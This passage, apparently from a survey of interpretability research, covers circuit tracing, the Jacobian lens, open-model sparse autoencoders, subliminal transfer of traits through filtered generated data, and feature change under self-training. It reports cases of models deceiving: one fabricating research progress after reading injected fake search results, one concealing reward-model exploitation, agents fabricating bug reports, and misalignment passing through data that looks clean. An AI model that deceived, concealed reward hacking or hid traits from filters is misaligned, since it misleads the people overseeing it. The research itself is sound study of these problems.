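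The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume.

In the citation example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The model seems to have a small addition table that it can use wherever a text requires addition.

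### The J-space

Circuit tracing needs a large trained dictionary and a new graph for every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for features in a cheaper way, by asking which directions in a layer make the model more likely to produce a given token, now or later. They calculate how a small change in an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ affects the last layer at the same and later positions, and average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

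$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The averaging removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the last layer into logits, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Applying these directions to an activation produces a ranked list of words. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly and works less well in early layers.

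The J-space is the set of activations that one can build from a few J-lens directions (usually at most 25) with no negative weights. Without the limit on the number of directions, they could describe nearly any activation, because there are more directions than dimensions. Within the limit, they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain.

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompt about webs, "spider" appeared in the lens, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps gave the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. They took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the directions for the answers, so the direction for "ant" probably doesn't work by containing some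 of the direction for "6".

The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. They found directions for concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. In one test, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it answered two-step questions like the one about spiders.

| What they exchanged | Naming: new concept among the top five outputs | Two-step questions: answer changed as intended |
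|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space produced most of the effect, although it made up only 6–7% of the variance in the first test and 10–15% in the second. This result is partly due to the method, because the lens's directions are chosen for their effect on the output. The two-step questions are more convincing, since the exchanged concept isn't the answer.

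One J-lens direction can also serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent in the model's answers. Across 16 kinds of question, though, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps of number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other form.

Other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. When the model had to continue a Spanish passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish even after "Spanish" was exchanged for "French" in the J-space. The same exchange changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it had to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected accuracy on sentiment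 classification and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on school mathematics fell less if the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

The comparison with a "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim a similarity in function, but they don't claim that the model has the brain's feedback loops or separate specialised modules, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, also concludes that the result doesn't settle whether a model has subjective experience.

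They also don't claim that the lens finds everything. It has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens, such as "prompt injection", and some of its word lists make no sense to them. It finds little in the first third of the network, and they can't tell whether there is little to find or the lens misses what is there.

### Features across an open model family

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven open models, which range from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. Most of the models have two versions per layer, which differ in how many dictionary entries can be active. In total, there are 544 dictionaries with over 36 million entries. The number of distinct features must be much smaller, because neighbouring layers and both versions will often have entries for the same property.

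The team uses entries for languages, writing styles, toxic text and repetition, among others. It finds them by comparing each entry's average strength on texts with and without a given property. In one example, a model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese partway through. An entry for Chinese was highly active, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. In another, strengthening an entry for classical Chinese changed the style of a story written in modern Chinese. Both examples were selected, so they don't show how often adjusting an entry works.

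One can suppress a feature for Chinese without changing the topic, which suggests that language and content are partly separate. Lindsey and colleagues found more direct evidence when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in all three languages. However, they had to set the new features to several times their natural strength.

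The Qwen Team also treats active entries as "micro-capabilities" and uses them to judge which skills a benchmark covers. This is a stronger assumption than the steering examples support, because an entry can be active on a mathematics problem without helping to solve it. The dictionaries are also TopK autoencoders, and it's unclear how complete they are. In tests on artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK autoencoders found almost all of the true features when all were equally common, but missed over half when some were much rarer than others.

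### Models of the world or collections of rules

Researchers disagree about whether such features form a model of whatever produced the data. The best-known evidence that they can form one comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Probes could read the contents of each square from the transformer's activations. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, its predicted moves changed to fit. This intervention tests whether the network represents the current state of the game and uses it to choose a move.

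Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict the orbits of planets would apply the underlying law to a new task. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they adapted it to predict the forces acting on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. Good predictions on the original task therefore don't guarantee that a model will apply the law to a new one.

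Orbits show why the two can come apart. Kepler described a planet's path with the equations

$$r=\frac{p}{1+e\cos\varphi},\qquad r^2\,\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=\text{constant}$$

where $r$ is the distance from the sun, $\varphi$ the angle, and $p$ and $e$ the size and shape of the ellipse. These are enough to predict where the planet will be, and neither mentions a force. A network that had learned something equivalent would have no particular reason to prefer Newton's law when it later had to predict forces. In Othello, by contrast, which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs, so the training task itself requires much of the board. The two results are therefore compatible: training seems to produce the structure that the predictions need, which may be less than the structure behind the data.

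The addition circuit is evidence for narrow rules, since each of its features covers one pair of final digits or one range of sizes. But the model combines these rules, and it uses the same ones in citations and tables. It can also apply rules in sequence. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, and further interventions confirmed the order. A model can therefore follow a general procedure across steps even if it carries out each step with memorised fragments.

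Cross-layer transcoders may also make a computation look more like a set of parallel rules than it is. If a network computes B from A and then C from B, a feature for A can write C directly into the later layers. Leaving out a feature for B lowers the sparsity penalty. The predicted output can be right even though the graph omits the step through B. Interventions on the original model can expose such errors, but only if someone thinks to test for the missing step.

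### Represented but not expressed

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. But the graph for that conversation showed the same rough estimate and digit table as before. The model had learned to explain addition from texts that explain it, separately from learning to add.

A model can also use a fact that the text doesn't state. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue passages with lines of fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. The model broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When they asked the model for the line's length, numbers appeared in the lens. The model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer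 to 65.

Some of their cases concern errors or objections. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, but the model's reply didn't mention them and reported research progress it had made up. In another experiment, the researchers wrote the start of Sonnet 4.5's answers, committing it to an option it had earlier rejected. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option.

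The lens can also detect the effects of training when the prompt is unrelated to that training. One model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to conceal this. At the start of its answers, even to simple arithmetic questions, "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 words in the lens. They never appeared there for a version of the model without that training. However, the researchers already knew what the model was hiding, and someone who didn't might have overlooked those two words among the 25.

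Training a model on text can change what it represents when it isn't writing that text. Gurnee and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 write short reflections on unfinished tasks, with ethical principles in its prompt, then removed the principles and fine-tuned the model on the reflections. They tested it on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated, without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" became more common in the lens. Removing 176 related directions raised the score to 0.22, but removing them from the original model didn't change its score.

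One can infer from these results that a model's text samples transmit only part of what it represents. The next model in a self-training loop is trained only on these samples, and the first model's activations affect them only through the token probabilities. No amount of text will reveal a feature that leaves all those probabilities unchanged. If a feature changes them slightly, a single text will usually not reveal it, but a large dataset may. For example, reliably distinguishing a word probability of 1.1% from one of 1% takes roughly 40,000 independent draws, and training sets are far larger than that.

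## How generated data passes on traits it does not mention

A student model can pick up a teacher's preference from such slight shifts in probability, even if nothing in the training data mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A developer who filters out every mention of an unwanted trait may therefore still pass it on.

### The number-sequence experiment

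In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. The team discarded completions that didn't fit the required format, so that the training data contained no words, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a student, the same base model without the prompt, on these numbers and asked for its favourite animal. The student had acquired the preference for owls. To measure how much of a change comes from training on numbers alone, they also trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the prompt.

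Preferences also passed to the student when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. Misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, spread in the same way as a fondness for animals.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service behind the original's main results. It confirmed the effect, but the size varied widely. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, the student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. When the teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen student named that animal less often than the control did. The effect was weaker in Gemma-3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Chess moves carried preferences less well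 than numbers, and single digits carried them better than three-digit numbers, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds seven tasks on which students acquire hidden traits, and argues that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry that trait. The results for Ministral suggest that this claim is too strong, at least if "carry" means that the data will change a student's behaviour.

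Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish sequences from a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 53% of the time, and they conclude that the two sets aren't meaningfully separable. But a student is trained on thousands of sequences. If the 53% isn't due to chance, the classifier would rank about 5,300 of 10,000 independent pairs correctly, which is six standard deviations above the 5,000 expected from guessing.

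Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer preferences between different base models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary language carried a trait between different architectures. Number sequences may just be a poor carrier between models, so generating data with an unrelated model may not be a reliable safeguard.

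### What a shared starting point guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, can't increase the student's loss on the objective that gave the teacher its trait.

For a language model trained on samples, the argument goes as follows. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $L$ the teacher's loss, for example one that rewards praise of owls. The teacher takes a small step $\varepsilon d$ with $d=-\nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student then trains on text $y$ that the teacher writes in response to prompts $x$. Its average update direction is

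$$g=\sum_y\big(p_{\theta_0+\varepsilon d}(y\mid x)-p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\big)\nabla\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)$$

Subtracting $p_{\theta_0}$ changes nothing, because a model's own samples give an average gradient of zero, as in naive self-training. For small $\varepsilon$, the difference in brackets is about $\varepsilon\,p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,\big(d\cdot\nabla\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\big)$, so

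$$d\cdot g\;\approx\;\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}}\Big[\big(d\cdot\nabla\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\big)^2\Big]\;\ge\;0$$

Suppose a teacher model takes a small training step, and a student with the same starting weights then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs. The dot product of the two steps is proportional to a square, so it can't be negative, and the student's step never points against the teacher's. This holds even if the prompts don't mention the trait the teacher learned, such as a preference for owls. If the student starts from different weights, the two gradients belong to different networks and their dot product can have either sign.

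However, the square can be zero or too small to matter, so the theorem guarantees only that the student won't move away from the trait, not that it will move noticeably towards it. The theorem also assumes that the student takes a single step from the shared starting point, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out. That paper studies longer training in small networks that classify handwritten digits, and attributes the transfer to gradients that stay aligned over many steps.

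The derivation doesn't cover the owl experiment, because the teacher there took no training step. It had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. Filtering the samples also affects what the student learns, and the derivation leaves this out. The theorem makes subliminal learning less surprising, but one still needs to explain how a preference for owls affects the numbers the teacher generates, and how training on those numbers gives the student the same preference.

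### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

Zur and colleagues (2025) suggested that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so making a certain number more likely also makes "owl" more likely. This could happen because the tokens' output vectors $u_k$ overlap, as features do in superposition. If the vectors for "087" and "owl" have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.1, then moving the hidden state along the "087" vector far enough to raise the logit of "087" by 1 also raises the logit of "owl" by 0.1.

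Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) object in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a student that had merely become more likely to say "cat" should also say it when asked for its least favourite animal. In practice, it never does. They also report that students still acquired the preference when Schrodi and colleagues removed entangled tokens from the training data.

Schrodi and colleagues instead found the signal in divergence tokens, the few positions in a text where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that excluding these tokens from the training loss eliminates the effect. This locates the signal but doesn't explain why a student that learns to write the teacher's numbers should also pick up the teacher's preference for an animal.

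### Learning the teacher's steering vector

Blank and colleagues look for the link between numbers and animals in the activations. They argue that the system prompt acts like a steering vector, adding roughly the same vector to the teacher's activations on every input, and that the student learns to add a similar one. They define

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{base}}(\text{trait prompt},x)-h_{\text{base}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

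$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)-h_{\text{base}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a request for numbers and $h$ is the residual stream just before the answer begins. The teacher vector measures what the preference prompt does to the base model, and the student vector measures what fine-tuning does to it.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b, with 10,000 filtered samples per student. The team trained the students with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune cheaply. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a small adapter:

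$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the inner dimension of the product $BA$, and $\alpha$ sets the scale of that product. With the rank of 8 used here, an adapter for a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 64,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the matrix itself.

During training, the cosine between the student's shift and the teacher vector rose steadily. For students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, it stayed at about 0.1. Chance would give 0.02 or less, so a little of the alignment comes from training on numbers in general.

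To test whether the student vector causes the preference, the team replaced the student's activation with the base model's value, only along that direction. This removed over half of the trait behaviour. Adding the vector to the base model produced the preference without fine-tuning. The team also removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, leaving its prompt in place. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When the team instead dropped the prompt and added the vector, students trained on the resulting numbers did acquire the preference.

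This suggests how training on numbers can pass on a preference for cats. Adding a vector that makes a model favour cats also changes which numbers it produces, in ways that depend on that model's weights. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves these changes in place. A student model can predict the numbers better by learning the vector, which also makes it favour cats. The same preference would change another model's numbers differently. Consistent with this, steering the model OLMo with its own preference vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

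If this account is right, a preference should transfer only when its vector can steer the model. Across 16 animals, the share of answers naming the animal under steering correlated with the share after subliminal training (r = 0.752). Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer them. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the preference appeared only after ten passes over the data instead of two. Students also learned random vectors from steered teachers, so the learning step doesn't depend on the vector having a meaning.

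The steering vector explains much, but not all, of the effect. In Qwen, removing the student vector left part of the preference for cats, and adding it to the base model didn't produce the full preference. Blank and colleagues also found much weaker subliminal learning in Gemma.

### Adapters, optimisers and prompts

Students in Blank and colleagues' study acquired no preference when the team updated all the weights instead of an adapter. This held for Qwen, Llama and OLMo. Students also acquired no preference when the team trained an adapter with plain gradient descent, although the loss fell about as low as with Adam, the usual optimiser.

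They think plain gradient descent fails because of a few parameters with very large gradients. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 100 and a thousand others have gradients of 0.1 that all push the model towards the teacher's vector. Plain gradient descent moves the first parameter 1,000 times as far as each of the others. Adam scales each step by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, so all of them move by similar amounts and the small gradients still have a combined effect. Nief and colleagues got the effect with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this.

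The theorem describes plain gradient descent on all the weights, the setting in which Blank and colleagues found no transfer. Their result is consistent with the theorem, because a student that barely moves towards the trait still satisfies it. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to when behaviour will change. In small networks, however, Cloud and colleagues found transfer after a single step of plain gradient descent.

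Nief and colleagues go further and call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. They varied the rank of the adapter and the system prompts used in training and testing. For a teacher that loved wolves, the percentage of Qwen's answers that mentioned wolves was as follows, compared with a baseline of 8.9%:

| Prompt in training → in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
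| Qwen's default → the same | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen's default → none | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| "You are ChatGPT ..." → the same | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 85.6 | 17.9 |

The effect is strongest at an intermediate adapter rank and nearly disappears when the prompt changes between training and testing. With Qwen's default prompt, which begins by naming the model, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" still recovered most of the preference for cats or eagles. The student seems to have learned to add the vector where its own name appears.

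Whether "artifact" is the right word depends on the kind of training one is worried about. These results are reassuring about pretraining, which updates all the weights, but less so about fine-tuning, since many developers use adapters and usually keep the same system prompt in training and use. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so it's unclear whether the original experiments used adapters.

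### When a neighbouring trait transfers instead

Most experiments check only whether the student acquires the teacher's own preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured what happens to the other possible answers. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a candidate answer $z'$, they averaged over ten questions $q$:

$$\mathrm{SL}(z,z')=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}\right]$$

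With 30 traits of one kind, such as colours or cities, this gives a table of 900 values. A teacher with a preference for emerald raised the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". Similar traits formed clusters in every combination of model, trait and data type tested.

The teacher's trait gained the most of 30 candidate answers in about a quarter of the 900 cases, compared with 3% expected by chance. The transfer therefore had some specificity, even though another answer gained more in 678 cases.

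Related traits can also compete during training. When a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored vermilion, its probabilities of naming the red shades all rose together for about 50 steps, after which "red" pulled ahead. By the end, the student was about 54,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red" (the geometric mean over the questions), but only 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion". A test for vermilion alone would have found almost no effect. Such competition might also explain why some of van der Weijden and colleagues' students named the teacher's animal less often than the controls did.

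Zhao and Zhong used their tables to compare the explanations. In 12 settings, they predicted each table from the effect of steering with the teacher's vector, and the predictions correlated with the actual tables at 0.35 to 0.81. Their three measures based on entangled tokens reached at most 0.44 and were often near zero. A broader measure of how similarly two preferences shift the number probabilities did fairly well, at 0.28 to 0.72. These results favour the steering explanation, but they are correlations, and the teachers and students always shared a base model.

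### Hidden traits in a self-training loop

Subliminal learning takes only one round of training, and it need not lower the quality of a model's output. Xie and Hu distinguish it from model collapse on these grounds, and add that the trait comes from outside, through a prompt or fine-tuning. Quality can still fall, as it did in van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, where the share of valid answers to the animal questions dropped from about 99% to 50% in Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for an animal. But a model could acquire a new preference while still using rare words and keeping its benchmark scores, so the usual measures of collapse might not detect the change.

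In a self-training loop, the teacher and the student always share a base model, but that isn't enough for a trait to spread. Naive self-training at temperature 1, with an unchanged prompt, doesn't push the trait up or down on average, so the model that writes the data has to differ from the one that trains on it. Loops often create such a difference. Developers may generate data with a prompt that they leave out in training, or restart training from the base model each round, as in ReST-EM, using data written by a later model. A quirk that the later model picked up from a faulty verifier could then reach the restarted model through solutions that look normal.

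Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives repeated restarts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples expressing a love of owls and had it write 30,000 number sequences. A filter kept those made up only of digits and punctuation, and the team trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. That copy wrote the numbers for the next, and so on for ten rounds, in three separate chains. They counted answers that mentioned owls, and also measured how far each student's activations had moved in the direction of the teachers' (using only the teachers of the other two chains):

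| | Teacher | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mentioning owls, default prompt | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Shift in activations, relative to the teacher | 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Answers mentioning owls, no system prompt | 80% | 1.1% | 0% |

After ten rounds, a fifth of answers still mentioned owls. This is a clear effect, since none of the base model's 300 answers did. Most of the drop in owl mentions came in the first round, and the decline slowed after that. A curve that levels off at 23% fits the answers slightly better than one that falls to zero, but ten rounds are too few to decide between them.

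Without a system prompt, the round-10 students never mentioned owls, although their activations still showed a shift towards the teachers'. To test whether this shift still concerned owls, Vo and colleagues added the difference between a round-10 student and the base model to the base model's activations. The base model then mentioned owls in 19% of answers without a system prompt. This required a vector almost as long as the activation itself, but equally long vectors from control chains produced no mentions of owls. The shift alone would have been weaker evidence, because students in a chain that never transmitted the preference still showed 15–18% of their teacher's shift under the default prompt.

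These three chains aren't typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for the high share of their sequences that passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some wrote words instead of numbers. All eight mentioned owls in every answer. In the chain that didn't transmit the preference, the teacher had written mostly text, so its first student had little to train on. A strong trait can therefore prevent its own transmission by making the teacher worse at its task.

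*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied traits such as sycophancy and superstitious optimism in text that openly expressed them. When each round fine-tuned the initial model on the newest text, the traits mostly held steady or faded. In one group of 270 runs, only 12 showed a clear increase, and increases usually came with less coherent text. A different training method might make a trait grow.

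They then tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. Each round started from the latest weights and trained the model to favour the latest model's responses over the initial model's. Traits now grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, while the text often stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the initial model each round almost always prevented this growth. The method reinforces any difference between the latest model and the initial one, so a difference that appears in one round is reinforced in the next. Vo and colleagues leave open whether a hidden trait would also grow in a loop without restarts.

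## Feature coverage and feature change across self-training

In the owl and sycophancy experiments, the researchers tracked traits they had planted. Researchers can also track many features at once by measuring which ones a generated dataset activates and which ones change in a model trained on it.

### Counting the features in a dataset

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, propose a measure called feature activation coverage. It compares a generated dataset with a reference set of texts for the same task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) processes both, and $F_{\text{ref}}$ and $F_{\text{gen}}$ are the task-relevant dictionary entries that activate on at least one text in each. Coverage is then

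$$\mathrm{FAC}=\frac{|F_{\text{ref}}\cap F_{\text{gen}}|}{|F_{\text{ref}}|}$$

Suppose the task is to detect harmful requests, and the reference set activates five relevant entries: theft, cheating, threats, slurs and self-harm. If the generated texts activate only theft, cheating and slurs, coverage is 3/5, or 60%. Adding a thousand more texts about theft would leave coverage at 60%, but adding one text containing a threat would raise it to 80%.

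One activation is enough for an entry to count, so coverage doesn't measure how common a feature is. An entry could go from being active in a tenth of all texts to one in a million without lowering the score. Coverage also depends on the size of the dataset. An entry that is active in one text out of 1,000 has an 82% chance of being absent from a sample of 200, even if the generator has lost nothing. Comparing the coverage of different rounds of a loop therefore requires equally large samples from each.

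### Writing data for the missing features

Li and colleagues use coverage to decide what to generate. They trained an SAE with 65,536 entries on a middle layer of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used GPT-4o mini to describe the entries and judge which were relevant to the task. For toxicity detection, it chose an entry that responds to questions about whom to rob and rejected one that responds to the word "According". Human annotators agreed with 84–86% of its choices in the samples they checked.

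The team then looks for relevant entries that the reference set activates and the starting data doesn't. For each one, a generator model writes a few texts based on the entry's description, and the SAE scores them. The generator then writes more texts, using one that activated the entry strongly and one that activated it weakly as examples. The team keeps the new texts that activate the entry most. The SAE is therefore the verifier, but it measures what a text activates, not whether the text is correct.

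In the toxicity task, the starting data missed 214 relevant entries. Li and colleagues report 81.78% coverage after generating 200 texts, which matches 175 out of 214. The published percentages therefore seem to count only the entries missing at first, not the whole reference set. They also depend on how strongly an entry must activate to count, and coverage falls to 45.8% when the threshold is 1 instead of 0.

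Across datasets from different methods, coverage correlated at 0.95 with the toxicity-detection score and at 0.72 to 0.88 with the scores on other tasks. A method that covers more features may also produce better texts in other ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show that coverage improves the scores. But when the team varied coverage within its own method, targeting 30%, 60% and 100% of the missing entries gave toxicity-detection scores of 45.6, 46.6 and 49.1. The score also rose with coverage when the number of texts stayed at 200.

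The paper reports toxicity scores for two kinds of training, which are easy to confuse. In one, the team trained LoRA adapters throughout the network. In the other, it froze the network and trained only the final classifier. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent:

| Training data | Adapters | Final classifier only |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Full human-annotated dataset | 49.6 | 44.3 |
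| Best competing synthesis method | 58.8 | 45.4 |
| Coverage-guided synthesis | 62.6 | 49.1 |

Both columns have the same baseline, so some of the 24-point gain with adapters may come from training more of the network. The comparison with the other synthesis methods avoids this problem and shows an advantage of about 4 points in both columns.

For instruction following, Li and colleagues found that training on 2,000 of their generated samples gave about the same result as training on 300,000 from an earlier method called Magpie. They measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, and took the 300,000-sample result from the Magpie paper. When they trained on only 2,000 Magpie samples, the model won 6.7% of comparisons, against 21.3% with their own samples. However, their default generator was the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1, while the model trained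 on its samples was the untuned Llama-3-8B. This is distillation, so it doesn't show how much a model can gain from its own samples.

### Does a model's own output work best?

The toxicity experiments are closer to self-training, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both generated the texts and was trained on them. When only the final classifier was trained, Llama's texts gave scores of 46.4 to 49.1, depending on the sampling temperature, compared with 44.6 to 45.0 for GPT-4o mini's texts. Li and colleagues suggest that a generator works better when it matches the model being trained. The gap might also exist because GPT-4o mini was less likely to write toxic requests.

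Their other results don't favour a model's own data so clearly. They tried every combination of Llama, Mistral and Qwen as the source of the missing features, the generator and the model being trained. Qwen gained 1.6 to 5.1 points more from data aimed at Llama's missing features than from data aimed at its own, and Llama gained most from data aimed at Mistral's. Llama was also the most reliable generator for the other models, so its advantage over GPT-4o mini may have little to do with training on its own output.

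None of these loops is closed, because information also enters through the reference set. For toxicity detection, that set contained 8,637 examples from a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants, including deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. The set gives the generator information about which subjects the starting data lacks. GPT-4o mini's relevance judgements add more outside information.

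The team ran one more round, looking for features still missing from the trained model's data. It found 113, and the new texts activated 64% of them. The toxicity score rose from 61.1 to 64.2. One more round isn't enough to show whether the gains would continue, and the team had the reference set available throughout.

Gains on reasoning tasks were small. School mathematics scores rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points across three models. Gains on a programming benchmark ranged from zero to 1.5 points. The published percentages fit a test of 131 problems on which the models solved zero, one and two more problems than before. Li and colleagues think that entries from a single layer can't capture reasoning that develops over several layers. The SAE also doesn't check whether a solution is right.

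*Qwen-Scope* applies a similar procedure to safety training. Its generated data activated 99.74% of the target entries, while the same number of safety-related texts written without targets did not activate many of them. High coverage is expected because the procedure keeps a text only if it activates its target, so the effect on behaviour is more informative. Qwen3-8B handled 71.8% of harmful and harmless requests correctly after training on 8,000 real safety examples, and 78.8% after training on 120,000. The Qwen Team reports that 4,000 real and 4,000 targeted examples came close to the larger dataset's result. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the data, so this was not self-training either.

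### Features in a collapsing loop

These methods deliberately add features to the data. In a loop that trains on everything it generates, one would expect features to disappear. Gu and colleagues used a separate network to measure how varied the answers were over the course of such a loop, but this doesn't show what happened inside the model.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, examined the internals of two open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, over five rounds of training. In each round, the model continued training from its current weights, using only text it had just generated. A control model trained for equally long on new real text. By the fifth round, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. The control is important because Pythia's perplexity also rose, from 23 to about 30,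 when it trained on real text.

The team trained SAEs on the original models and applied them unchanged to the later ones. Compared with the controls, these SAEs fitted the self-trained models less and less well. In Gemma, the fit hardly changed at layer 5, but worsened moderately at layer 12 and a lot at layer 19.

A poor fit could mean that features have vanished or only that their directions have moved. To check, the team continued training each dictionary on the later model's activations, which removed most of the gap in reconstruction. But in Pythia, probes limited to the best one, two or five entries still did worse than in the control, while probes using all the entries did about as well, so the information was still there but had spread over more entries.

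Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity penalty. It rebuilds an activation $h$ as $WW^\top h$, where the columns of $W$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. If one rotates these directions with a matrix $Q$, the reconstruction stays the same:

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top=WQQ^\top W^\top=WW^\top$$

The individual entries do change, though. Suppose one entry holds $a$ and another holds $b$, and each is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the entries hold $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. A probe that reads only the first entry can now predict $a$ correctly only 75% of the time instead of 100%, because that entry is zero whenever $a$ and $b$ differ. A probe that reads both entries still recovers $a$ every time.

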